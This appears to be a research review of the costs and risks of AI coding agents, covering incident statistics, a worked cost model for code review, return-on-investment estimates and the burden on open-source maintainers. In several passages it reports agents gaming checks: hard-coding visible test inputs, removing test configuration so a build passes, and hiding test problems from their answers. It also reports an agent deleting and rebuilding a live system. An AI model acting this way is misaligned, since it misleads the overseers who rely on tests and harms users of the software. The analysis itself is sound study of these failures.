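Records from many companies can show whether failures become more common as AI use grows, even when the cause of each failure is unclear. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest AI use.

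| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

The 31.3% in the last row is a relative increase, not the share of pull requests that went unreviewed. For example, if 10 in every 100 pull requests had no review before, a 31.3% increase would bring that to about 13.

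The two incident figures are hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36% (1.579 / 1.162 = 1.36). For the ratio to rise by the reported 242.7%, merged pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. The bug figures agree much better, since the same calculation gives a 33% rise in bugs per pull request and Faros found 28.7%.

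Faros does not explain the difference. A few teams that started with very few incidents may have pulled up the average. Suppose two teams each merge 1,000 pull requests in both periods. One goes from 1 incident to 6, a rise of 500%, and the other stays at 10. The average rise is 250%, but their combined total rises only 45%, from 11 to 16. The figures may also come from different sets of teams. The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents is therefore a safer guide to the extra harm than the claim that the risk per pull request more than tripled.

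Larger pull requests could explain much of the rest. Pull requests had 28.7% more bugs but were 51.3% bigger, so bugs per changed line would have fallen by about 15% (1.287 / 1.513 = 0.85). This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows that the bug figures do not establish that the code itself got worse. Faros plans to examine the effect of size in a later edition.

The comparison also doesn't establish that AI caused the extra incidents. AI use grew over the two years, so a team's high-use quarters will usually be its most recent. The effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as layoffs, a bigger product or better recording of incidents, would be counted as effects of AI. A team under deadline pressure might also use more AI and make more mistakes. Chen and Stratton's comparison with firms that had not yet adopted agents guards against some of these problems,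 and they estimated a far smaller rise in review time, 56%.

Faros also left out measures that had no statistically significant correlation with AI use. Some of its results could be based on as few as six companies. Agents that started work on their own opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the results mainly describe developers using AI tools.

Faros sells software that managers use to track engineering work and control it through enforced workflows. It benefits when managers worry about the effects of AI, though its data also include results that favour AI tools, such as a 66.2% rise in completed epics per developer.

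### A survey of engineering leaders

In a survey from October 2026, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had suffered an outage or other incident in live software "linked to" AI coding tools in the previous six months. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, paraphrases the question this way and reports that the 300 respondents, who answered in July and August, were senior leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software.

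That wording covers a very wide range of events. A leader could answer yes because an agent wrote a faulty line, or because an engineer followed bad advice, as at Amazon. A brief incident counts as much as a six-hour outage. A firm also needs only one such event, so the percentage will be high even if AI contributes to few failures. If a firm has 40 incidents in six months and each has a 4% chance of a link to AI, the chance of at least one is:

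1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.80

The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells debugging tools and works on AI-powered analysis of what causes failures, so it benefits if firms think they need help with debugging.

The respondents may also have been wrong about what caused their incidents. In the same survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination (a confident but false statement) had led to a misdiagnosis of a problem's root cause. If engineers use AI to investigate outages, some of their incident records will contain the AI's mistakes.

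### What an incident record would need

To show that a shortcut caused an outage, an investigator has to establish that the agent's change caused the failure and that the agent had passed a check without doing the work. Engineers write most incident reports to restore service and prevent a repeat, so the reports may not include evidence that the agent took a shortcut.

| What to record | What it would help establish |
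|---|---|
| The request, with the tests and instructions the agent could see | Which check the agent might have gamed |
| The model version, the agent's commands and its edits | Whether it altered a test or wrote code for particular test inputs |
| Later human edits, and what the approver saw | Whether a person introduced the fault or could have caught it |
| Access rights and deployment checks at the time | Why the fault reached users and spread |
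| A rerun of the failure with and without the agent's change | Whether the change caused the outage |
| New tests of the same requirement | Whether the agent had done the work or only passed the visible tests |

Suppose the online shop's checkout stops whenever a parcel weighs seven kilograms. The log shows that the agent read the three test weights and wrote a line of code for each. New tests at other weights also fail, and the checkout works once a developer replaces the function with the full price list. Together, these findings would be strong evidence that the agent took a shortcut. If the log showed that the agent had tried to implement the whole list but misread one row, the outage would be the result of an honest mistake.

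The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, because Gomez found that agents often mentioned a problem with the tests in their reasoning or code comments but left it out of the submitted answer.

By this standard, the Amazon outage involving the wiki does not look like a shortcut, because the agent gave bad advice and had no known check to game. The Kiro case is unclear because the published accounts do not include the original request. Deleting and rebuilding the system might have been a shortcut if an engineer had asked Kiro to repair a fault and the only check was whether the system started again. It was an error if Kiro misidentified the live system as a disposable copy.

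A customer seeking compensation may not need to prove that an agent took a shortcut, because the legal question is usually whether the product was defective. A firm that wants to know how often shortcuts cause outages would have to keep the same records for agent changes that caused failures, agent changes that didn't, and human changes.

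## What a missed shortcut costs and who pays: a worked estimate

A firm may never learn whether a shortcut caused an outage, but it still has to decide how long people should spend checking an agent's work. It can compare the options with rough figures for three of the costs defined at the start: verifying (*V*), reworking (*R*) and escaping (*E*).

As before, *d* is the chance that a change arrives with a serious fault, *s* is the chance that checking finds it, and *r* is the cost of repairing it at review. The review takes *t* hours at an hourly cost of *w*. A fault that escapes causes harm with probability *q*, and the harm costs *L*. (In the first section *L* was the average loss over all escaped faults, which is *q* × *L* here.)

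*V* = *t* × *w*

*R* = *d* × *s* × *r*

*E* = *d* × (1 − *s*) × *q* × *L*

### An illustrative change

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes have a serious fault, and a half-hour review at $100 an hour catches half of those faults. Repairing a fault found in review costs $100. Of the faults that escape review, 30% cause harm, each costing $5,000.

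A caught fault costs $100 to repair. A missed one costs $1,500 on average, because three in ten cost $5,000 each and the rest do no harm. This example assumes that 15 more minutes of review would raise the share of faults caught from 50% to 80%.

| Cost per change | No review | 30-minute review | 45-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying, *V* | $0 | $50 | $75 |
| Reworking, *R* | $0 | $5 | $8 |
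| Escaping, *E* | $150 | $75 | $30 |
| Total | $150 | $130 | $113 |
| Cost to a team that bears a fifth of *E* | $30 | $70 | $89 |

The extra 15 minutes cost $25. They reduce the expected loss by $45 but add $3 of repairs, so they save $42 and are worth the money.

A team that bears only a fifth of the loss gets $9 of the $45. After the extra repairs it saves $6, so it has no financial reason to spend $25 on the longer review. It would have to bear at least 62% of the loss for that review to pay for itself. On these figures, the team's cheapest option is no review at all, which costs it $30 per change and customers or other departments $120. The financial reason to review code can therefore be weak, though real teams have other reasons, such as their reputation and the need to understand their own product.

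### Does a fault cost more to repair later?

In the example, a harmful fault costs 50 times as much after release as at review. This ratio resembles a familiar claim in software engineering that fixing a defect late can cost up to 100 times as much as fixing it early. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the claim to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related work. Boehm's data came from large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies.

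Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each fault arose, when they removed it and how long the fix took.

| Fault arose in | Removed in | Median minutes | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements | System test | 24 | 126 |
| Coding | Code review | 10 | 35 |
| Coding | Acceptance test | 16 | 60 |

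Late repairs often took somewhat longer, but nearly all the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The largest clear increase was threefold. Menzies and colleagues suggest that late repairs did take much longer when programmers used punch cards, but that modern tools and development methods may have removed the effect, or that it may occur only in very large systems.

The study's data stop before delivery, so they can't show what a repair costs once customers are using the software, when someone may have to trace the fault from a vague complaint and install a new version on many machines. Toshiba and IBM staff have reported ratios of more than 100 for large projects after delivery, but without publishing the underlying data. All 171 of the study's projects used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, and two of the four researchers worked for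 the institute that developed it.

If late repair were the only harm, the extra 15 minutes of review in the example would pay for themselves only if *L* were at least $3,111, or 31 times the $100 repair. The multiple for coding faults in Menzies and colleagues' data is only 1.6.

But *L* also includes the losses the fault causes before anyone repairs it. Correcting the shop's delivery function might take ten minutes whether it is done this week or next year, but by next year the shop would have shipped a year of parcels for free. The case for careful review therefore does not depend on the hundredfold claim. A firm that uses that claim should check whether the expense of its own late faults comes from repairing them or from the losses they cause before repair.

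### Which input decides the result?

Evidence gives only loose limits for most of the inputs:

- **Faults.** Agents in Cuadron and Gupta's tests failed about 5% of isolated requests, and some good models failed around 30% of requests within long chains. The rate also depends on when one counts. *Between the Commits* (2026) found errors in 15 of the 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code for one project, but all 15 had gone before the code was committed, and only four were in the program itself (the rest concerned its tests).
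- **Catch rate.** AI reviewers have caught between a third and four-fifths of known faults in recent tests with the best models. The human rate for agent code is unknown.
- **Time and wages.** A review of 15 to 90 minutes is an assumption. The wage has better support. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), from its DORA research team, uses a full employment cost of $176,000 a year, or $100 an hour over 1,760 working hours. Pay varies widely between countries, so the range here is $50 to $150.
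- **Repair at review.** The low figure of $17 is Menzies and colleagues' ten minutes at $100 an hour. The high figure of $200 is an assumption.
- **Chance of harm.** Attackers exploit about 1.4% of publicly recorded security flaws, which gives a low figure for one kind of fault. The high figure of 50% is a guess.
- **Loss.** A harmless-looking fault might cost $100 to put right. Google's sample figure for a failed release is $400,000, for four hours of disruption at $100,000 an hour.

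The next table changes one input at a time. The fourth column gives the total cost of a change with a 30-minute review, and the last shows where the extra 15 minutes of review stop being worthwhile.

| Input | Example | Range tried | Cost per change | Break-even for the extra review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a fault, *d* | 10% | 5% to 30% | $90 to $290 | 6% |
| Faults caught, *s* | 50% | 30% to 80% | $158 to $88 | A rise of 18 points |
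| Review time, *t* | 30 minutes | 15 to 90 minutes | $105 to $230 | 25 extra minutes |
| Hourly cost, *w* | $100 | $50 to $150 | $105 to $155 | $168 |
| Repair at review, *r* | $100 | $17 to $200 | $126 to $135 | $667 |
| Chance of harm, *q* | 30% | 1.4% to 50% | $59 to $180 | 19% |
| Loss from harm, *L* | $5,000 | $100 to $400,000 | $57 to $6,055 | $3,111 |

The result depends mainly on the loss, *L*. If it is $400,000, the longer review pays for itself even when only one change in 1,400 is faulty. If it is $100, no fault rate can justify the review, because a repair costs more than the $30 expected loss. Several other inputs can change a close decision, but none affects the amount at stake as much. Wages and repair costs cannot reverse the decision anywhere in their ranges.

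A team can easily underestimate *L* from its own experience. Suppose that 99 of every 100 harmful faults cost $500 each and the hundredth costs $450,500. The average is then $5,000, which makes the extra review worth buying. A team that has seen only the $500 faults would put the average at $500 and decide against the review.

The loss also differs between changes in the same codebase. A mislabelled chart on an internal page may cost a few dollars, whereas a fault in the checkout can stop every sale, so it makes little sense to spend the same half hour checking both.

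### How much does more checking find?

The example assumed that 15 extra minutes would add 30 percentage points to the catch rate, which is generous because the first 30 minutes added only 50. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) uses almost the same cost formula but lets the chance of finding a fault depend on the effort spent. One of the curves it suggests has diminishing returns, because reviewers find the obvious faults first.

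If each half hour finds half of the faults that remain, a 45-minute review catches:

1 − 0.5^1.5 ≈ 65%

The extra 15 minutes would then save about $20 and cost $25, so they would not be worth it even if the team bears the whole loss. Total cost would be lowest with a review of about 29 minutes. Wagner also considers an S-shaped curve, in which a reviewer finds few defects until they understand the code and then finds many more, which could justify the longer review. Wagner had too little data to choose between the curves, and the studies of agent code don't establish which is right either.

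A second AI review may be a cheaper way to catch more shortcuts. At $3, roughly the cost of a Claude Opus 5 review in Yang and colleagues' study, it would pay for itself in the example if it raised the catch rate by about two percentage points. False alarms would increase that to about three points if the AI wrongly flagged 9% of sound changes and a person spent ten minutes on each one.

Small experiments suggest that a second pass can add much more than that, though their results are fragile. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight cases and ran each AI review three times. One pass found the defect in 14 of the 24 attempts, and two versions of a two-pass review found it in 18 and 22. The better result was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0625) after a correction for the tendency of attempts at the same case to succeed or fail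 together. The p-value was 0.017 when Kwon treated all 24 attempts as independent.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that defect coverage rose from 57% with one AI session to 84% with a panel of three AI reviewers, but the test used only five items from the project's own work. Yang and colleagues' much larger study found that combining three reviews added less than five points.

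The kind of fault may matter more than the number of review passes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions. Claude found every textbook error, such as a loop that ended one step early. When the bug broke an industry convention, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. One function divided an annual insurance premium by 365 days when the industry's rule called for the actual number of days. A reviewer who doesn't know that rule wouldn't find the bug by reading for another hour, but might if the specification included a sentence stating the rule.

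Baolin and Harvey recommend sending AI comments to the author while the code is still being written, so that the reviewer doesn't spend time on faults the author could have removed.

### Google's return-on-investment model

Firms usually make a broader calculation when they decide whether to buy AI tools. Google's DORA model estimates the first-year return for a sample company with 500 technical staff:

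| Item | First-year effect |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved (12.5%, or an hour a day) | +$11,000,000 |
| Revenue from six extra features | +$990,000 |
| Extra downtime | −$344,000 |
| Tools, training and infrastructure | −$5,065,000 |
| Lower productivity while staff adapt (15% for three months) | −$3,300,000 |
| Net benefit | +$3,281,000 |

The net benefit is 39% of the investment. Google calls the calculation a "high-uncertainty estimate" and invites firms to enter their own numbers.

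The report describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend auditing AI output, which is "not modeled as a direct cost". It is included indirectly, in the three-month dip and in the hour saved each day, which is supposed to be what remains after checking. A manager who takes that hour from a survey of time saved writing code will therefore leave out much of the cost of checking that code.

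The omission would matter because the return depends mostly on the hour saved. If staff spent another 15 minutes a day on checking, the return would fall from 39% to about 6%, and at a net saving of 42 minutes it would be zero. Google notes that published estimates range from 40 to 150 minutes, which would put the return anywhere from a small loss to more than 200%.

Other estimates of time saved vary just as widely. Bhati cites field experiments with 4,867 developers in which AI assistance increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, and an early-2025 trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. Both predate current agents. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said they saved at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in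 a year. Ten hours is twice Google's assumption, so the average saving could still exceed the break-even point, but the decline is a reason for caution.

Failures have much less influence on Google's result. The model includes an "instability tax" because AI use was associated with both higher output and less stable releases in DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In the model's sample calculation, releases rise from 50 to 56 a year and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. The failure rate would have to reach about 21% to wipe out the net benefit. Even the 58% rise in monthly incidents that Faros reported would lower the return only to about 36%.

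This is consistent with the worked example, where the loss determined the result. The example was about how carefully to check a change, while Google's model is about whether to use AI at all, and it spreads a few failures over the work of 500 people. If they merged 50,000 pull requests a year, the $1,344,000 of expected downtime would come to about $27 per pull request, compared with $75 for escaped faults in the example.

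Google's figure is lower partly because it includes only downtime. It leaves out harm that can happen while every service is running, such as a leak of customer data or a year of wrong delivery charges. It also covers only one year, so it excludes faults that surface later, and the firm's downtime cost may not include what its customers lose.

The survey's effects on individual effectiveness and instability cannot be subtracted from each other, because each is measured relative to how much that outcome normally varies, not in hours. Google is therefore wrong to conclude from the larger effect on individual effectiveness that developers must gain more time than they lose to instability.

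The sample's prices also look low for agents. It allows $330 a year per person for licences and usage, which would buy about 49 tasks at $6.72 each, the average for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode at its "High" setting. Google sells AI tools and consulting, so it has an interest in a favourable result, but it publishes the formulas and anyone can change the inputs.

### The verification tax as a ratio

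Bhati uses the same phrase for the ratio introduced earlier, (*V* + *R*) / *G*. Unlike Google's model, this ratio counts checking separately. But it leaves out escaped faults, even though Bhati's description of the tax includes them.

With the $6.72 task as the generating cost, the three arrangements in the worked example give:

| | No review | 30-minute review | 45-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
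| Verification tax, (*V* + *R*) / *G* | 0 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| *V* + *R* + *E* | $150 | $130 | $113 |

The tax is lowest where the total cost is highest. It would also double if model prices halved and the amount of checking stayed the same. Bhati proposes cutting verification costs only while reliability stays fixed, so a firm following that advice has to know how many faults its checks miss.

Bhati also suggests counting a change as output only after it has passed every check that its level of risk requires. This would stop firms from treating unreviewed code as finished work. But a shortcut built to pass those checks would still count, so at least one check should be hidden from the agent.

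Another of Bhati's formulas is closer to the worked example. It starts with a plan's expected value and subtracts its costs, its expected failure losses and the human attention it needs, using weights that each organisation chooses. A team that gives failure losses a weight of one-fifth will reject the longer review, as the team in the example did.

### Inputs nobody has measured

None of the studies measures how often people miss faults in ordinary agent code. A simple audit won't supply the figure because serious faults are too rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a 100-item sample with two defects, where one miss moves the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. A team can get a steadier estimate by including many known faults in the sample and then adjusting for how common each kind is in real work.

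There is also no measurement of how often shortcuts occur in everyday pull requests, and any rate would soon be out of date. In August 2026, tests on main branches were passing more often after a five-year low, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the testing company CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit. Agents may be causing test failures less often, but the higher pass rate is little evidence about faults that tests miss.

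The largest gaps in the data are the chance of harm and the size of the loss. Incident records leave out escaped faults that caused no trouble, and without those nobody can calculate *q*. Few firms publish what an incident cost. Data for this kind of formula was already scarce before AI agents wrote code. Wagner's *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006) reviewed 68 papers for such data and found that cost data was limited and catch rates were hard to determine for individual faults.

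A firm can measure wages, repair times and, with some effort, minutes of review from its own records. It could estimate *L* by adding up the costs of a sample of past incidents, including refunds, staff time and lost customers. If it also recorded who paid each cost, it could see whether the people who set the review time bear close to 62% of the loss.

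## Incentives to adopt coding agents, and the cost to open-source maintainers

In the worked example, a team that bears only a fifth of the loss has no reason to spend $25 on a review that saves $42. Bearing only part of the loss can also distort the earlier decision to use an agent at all. Suppose an agent saves a developer an hour, worth $100, on a change. A colleague then spends an extra $60 worth of time reviewing it, and the expected loss from faults rises by $70. The developer finishes early and has one more merged change to show at the next appraisal, but the firm and its customers are together $30 worse off.

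These numbers are invented, and a better model could reverse the result. If it halved the extra loss to $35, everyone together would be $5 better off. The developer would use the agent either way, so developers' choice to use agents is weak evidence about whether the gains exceed the costs. The gains also come before the losses. A manager sees the merged change this week, but a fault may surface next year, when the developer has moved to another team.

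There is a reasonable case that the total is already positive. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or slightly less likely. The data end in November 2025, and both models and checking tools have improved since. But the study covers only merged changes, so it leaves out the work of getting them accepted.

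### Do developers know how much time they save?

Developers can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them roughly 20% faster. METR (2025) considered this misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold in general.

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed each task in advance and were then randomly assigned to do it with or without AI. The 10 developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

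METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones. The developers recorded only their own time, so neither experiment shows whether their colleagues later spent more time.

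People can also save time with AI without making their work much more valuable. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but matters little to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

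In an analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) suggests that AI might speed up the writing of low-stakes code more than 20-fold, although such code could be worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. At 20 times the speed, an hour's work would then produce one to four times the usual value (20 × 0.05 to 20 × 0.20), while a manager who counts lines of code would record a 20-fold increase.

### Is checking the scarce input?

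Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between output and value to spread through the economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) They argue that automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly. Agents can therefore do more and more work that people cannot afford to check.

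Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones. The examples here are illustrative:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: a short function with thorough tests | Runaway Risk Zone: a huge change to a payment system |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone: replacing a broken server | Pure Tacit Zone: judging what customers will want in ten years |

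In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm can profit from releasing unverified work because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues call this externality, a cost imposed on others, a "Trojan Horse". They also expect human checking to weaken, because firms that automate junior work train fewer future experts, and experts who record their knowledge help train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI. They consider using AI to verify AI a false economy because both miss the same errors.

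Software is a good test of this argument, and much of the evidence supports it. Review slowed at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and the NBER study found that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. CircleCI analysed 28 million automated test runs, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly, and found that total activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main branch, which holds the accepted code, fell by 7% for the median team. Three AI reviews combined also caught far fewer bugs than three independent reviews would have, which gives some support to the worry about shared blind spots.

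But machines can do some of the verification. An AI review that costs about $3 can find many of the bugs that people miss, and a project can run the same tests on a thousand changes. It is also unclear whether firms and projects are moving towards unverified code. Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges had become much rarer by early 2026, although they were still common in Amplifying's tracker that August.

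Careful human checking is therefore scarce today, but the evidence does not show that the shortage must get worse. Whether it does depends partly on whether agents learn to game automatic checks, because people would then have to do more of the checking themselves.

### Cheap pull requests, unpaid reviewers

Open source is the clearest case of checking falling to people who didn't produce the code, because a stranger can submit a change that an unpaid maintainer must then review. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* states, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

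Contributors can benefit even if the project doesn't. Neil (2026), a maintainer, writes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that accepted contributions are valuable to job seekers because recruiters look for them on GitHub profiles. A job seeker can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit fixes, without ever using the software.

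Suppose a pull request costs $2 to generate and an accepted one is worth $500 to a job seeker. Submitting is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of acceptance, since the expected benefit is $5. At that rate, maintainers who spend ten minutes on each pull request spend about 17 hours for every change they accept.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with "slop", "AI spam" or a similar term in the title or label. It found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed near that level until the data ended in July. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, received 42% of these pull requests.

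The count is a minimum because many maintainers reject bad changes without labelling them. Some of the rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". Of the flagged pull requests, 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of those within about six hours. Maintainers closed about 90% of them, and bots or the submitters closed the rest. At ten minutes each, July's 335 flagged pull requests would have taken 56 hours in total, which is a modest burden across all the affected projects. Plausible changes that need a proper review probably take up much more of maintainers' time, and this count misses them.

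Maintainers most often said they rejected the flagged changes because the changes broke the project's AI policy (141 cases), made no sense to them (122) or looked AI-generated (117). In another 439 cases, they gave no reason. A few of the changes look like shortcuts. For example, one pull request to Uptime Kuma, a monitoring tool, removed the configuration for the project's automated tests so that the build would pass.

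### Why maintainers reject agents' work

Most agent pull requests are not slop, and maintainers often reject them for reasons unrelated to the code. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read the discussion around 353 rejected agent pull requests.

| Why the pull request failed | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as broken tests | 35.7% |
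| Workflow, such as a duplicate or a change that another had replaced | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

Clear failures make up just over half of the rejections with a visible reason. A rejection rate therefore overstates how often agents write bad code, though maintainers still spend time recognising duplicates.

Accepted changes can also take work from reviewers. Among 364 merged agent pull requests, reviewers asked for revisions in 7.7% and edited another 7.7% themselves. They often supplied missing tests or adapted the change to the project's conventions, work the contributor could have done.

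Merge rates are also a poor guide to quality. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers merged 82.6% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot, but the median Codex pull request was open for only about a minute. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of agent pull requests were merged within a minute, and credits the agents with doing well on narrow tasks. A minute is too short for a careful review, so in many of these cases developers were probably approving work they had requested themselves.

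### What projects and GitHub changed in 2026

Some projects now refuse AI-generated work. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of contribution policies, quotes the photo manager Immich: "We ask you not to open PRs generated with an LLM." The browser engine Servo and the operating system Redox also ban AI-generated contributions. The code library stb goes further and refuses bug reports analysed with AI.

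Bans are still uncommon: Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, reports that 24 of the 221 projects in the catalogue had one by 20 November. Most of the others accept AI-assisted work on conditions, such as disclosure or human review. Raskin and colleagues describe several such rules. The trading program Freqtrade asks contributors to disclose AI use, typescript-eslint requires a person to write the description, and Transformers does not accept AI-generated code as a first contribution. Disclosure rules are hard to enforce, and contributors had disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests.

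Other projects changed who may contribute or what they pay for. Ghostty, a terminal program, moved towards contribution by invitation, with a discussion before anyone submits code. On 31 January, the file-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. Chiang reports that more than 15% of submissions used to identify real vulnerabilities, but that fewer than 5% did from 2025. Maintainers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports per real flaw to reading more than 20.

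GitHub gave maintainers several new controls:

| 2026 | What maintainers can do |
|---|---|
| By February | Accept pull requests only from approved collaborators, or turn them off |
| 17 June | Limit how many pull requests an outside user can have open at once |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators report problems |
| August | Set one pull request limit for all of an organisation's projects |
| 28 October | Exempt older accounts, or people with enough merged changes, from the limit |

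GitHub (2026) introduced the June limit to reduce repeated low-quality submissions, and GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes the August extension. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told the steering committee of GRASS, an open-source mapping program, that he had left the exemption list empty so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

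GitHub acknowledges that these restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most. Chiang is more worried about closing problem reports to outsiders, because reporting problems is the main way people who don't write code can help. Chiang also warns against treating the limits as a security measure. The backdoor in the compression tool xz, for example, came from an account the project already trusted.

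### When users never meet the maintainer

Agents could harm open source even if they wrote perfect code and never sent a bad pull request. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents reduce the attention maintainers get from users. Many maintainers benefit when users visit their websites, because some visitors buy a paid version or offer the maintainer a job. If an agent chooses and installs the software, the user may never learn its name. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, says traffic to its documentation has fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue nearly 80%, although the toolkit is more popular than ever.

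In Koren and colleagues' model, developers pay to build a program before they know how good it will be. They publish it only if the expected reward covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Users then choose a program and decide whether to use it directly or through an agent. Developers earn a reward only from direct use.

If a share *v* of users work through agents, the reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of its old level. AI also makes new programs cheaper to build, because developers can reuse existing software more easily:

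new development cost / old development cost = (1 − *v*)^(β/θ)

Here β is the importance of existing software in making new software, and θ measures how readily users switch between direct use and agents. Koren and colleagues set β to 1/3 and θ to 3. If 70% of users work through agents, the cost of development falls by about an eighth (0.3^(1/9) ≈ 0.87), but the reward falls by 70%. Developers would start as many projects as before only if the reward fell by no more than 11%.

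The paper's formulas, with its preferred values, imply that 70% fewer programs are published, about 74% fewer projects are started, and users are roughly 36% worse off, even though each program is easier to use. No individual user has a reason to prevent this, because one person's visit to a website makes almost no difference.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all of maintainers' rewards come from direct users. Companies already contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly in employees' time, and those contributions need not fall when fewer people read the documentation. The 70% figure is also illustrative rather than measured. If only professional developers use AI while everyone else still deals with projects directly, the model predicts more projects and better software. The paper's title is therefore too strong, though projects that depend on attracting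 visitors are clearly at risk.

Koren and colleagues do not separately model the work of judging outsiders' changes, but it would be part of the cost of publishing and maintaining a program. In their model, doubling that cost would halve the number of published programs but raise their average quality.

### Changing what people are paid for

A firm can reduce the incentive to produce unchecked code by changing what it measures. It could count a change only after, say, 90 days without a reversal or repair. But a fault may stay hidden for longer, and a team may put off a needed repair so that the change still counts. The firm could also charge the author's team for review time and later incidents. In the example at the start of this section, that team would pay the full $130 in extra costs and would use the agent only if it saved more than that.

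An open-source project cannot charge strangers for reviewing their code, and GitHub's limit on open pull requests is a weak substitute. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom had submitted only one, so even a lifetime limit of one per person would have let 60% of the pull requests through.

A refundable deposit would discourage people from submitting pull requests that are unlikely to be accepted. The job seeker with a 1% chance of success expects a net gain of $3 from submitting, so a deposit of just over $3, lost on rejection, would turn that into an expected loss. It would have little effect on someone with a 60% chance. But Peralta and colleagues found that only about a third of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures, so a project should keep the deposit only when the work was careless. Even a few dollars could deter a student in a poor country.

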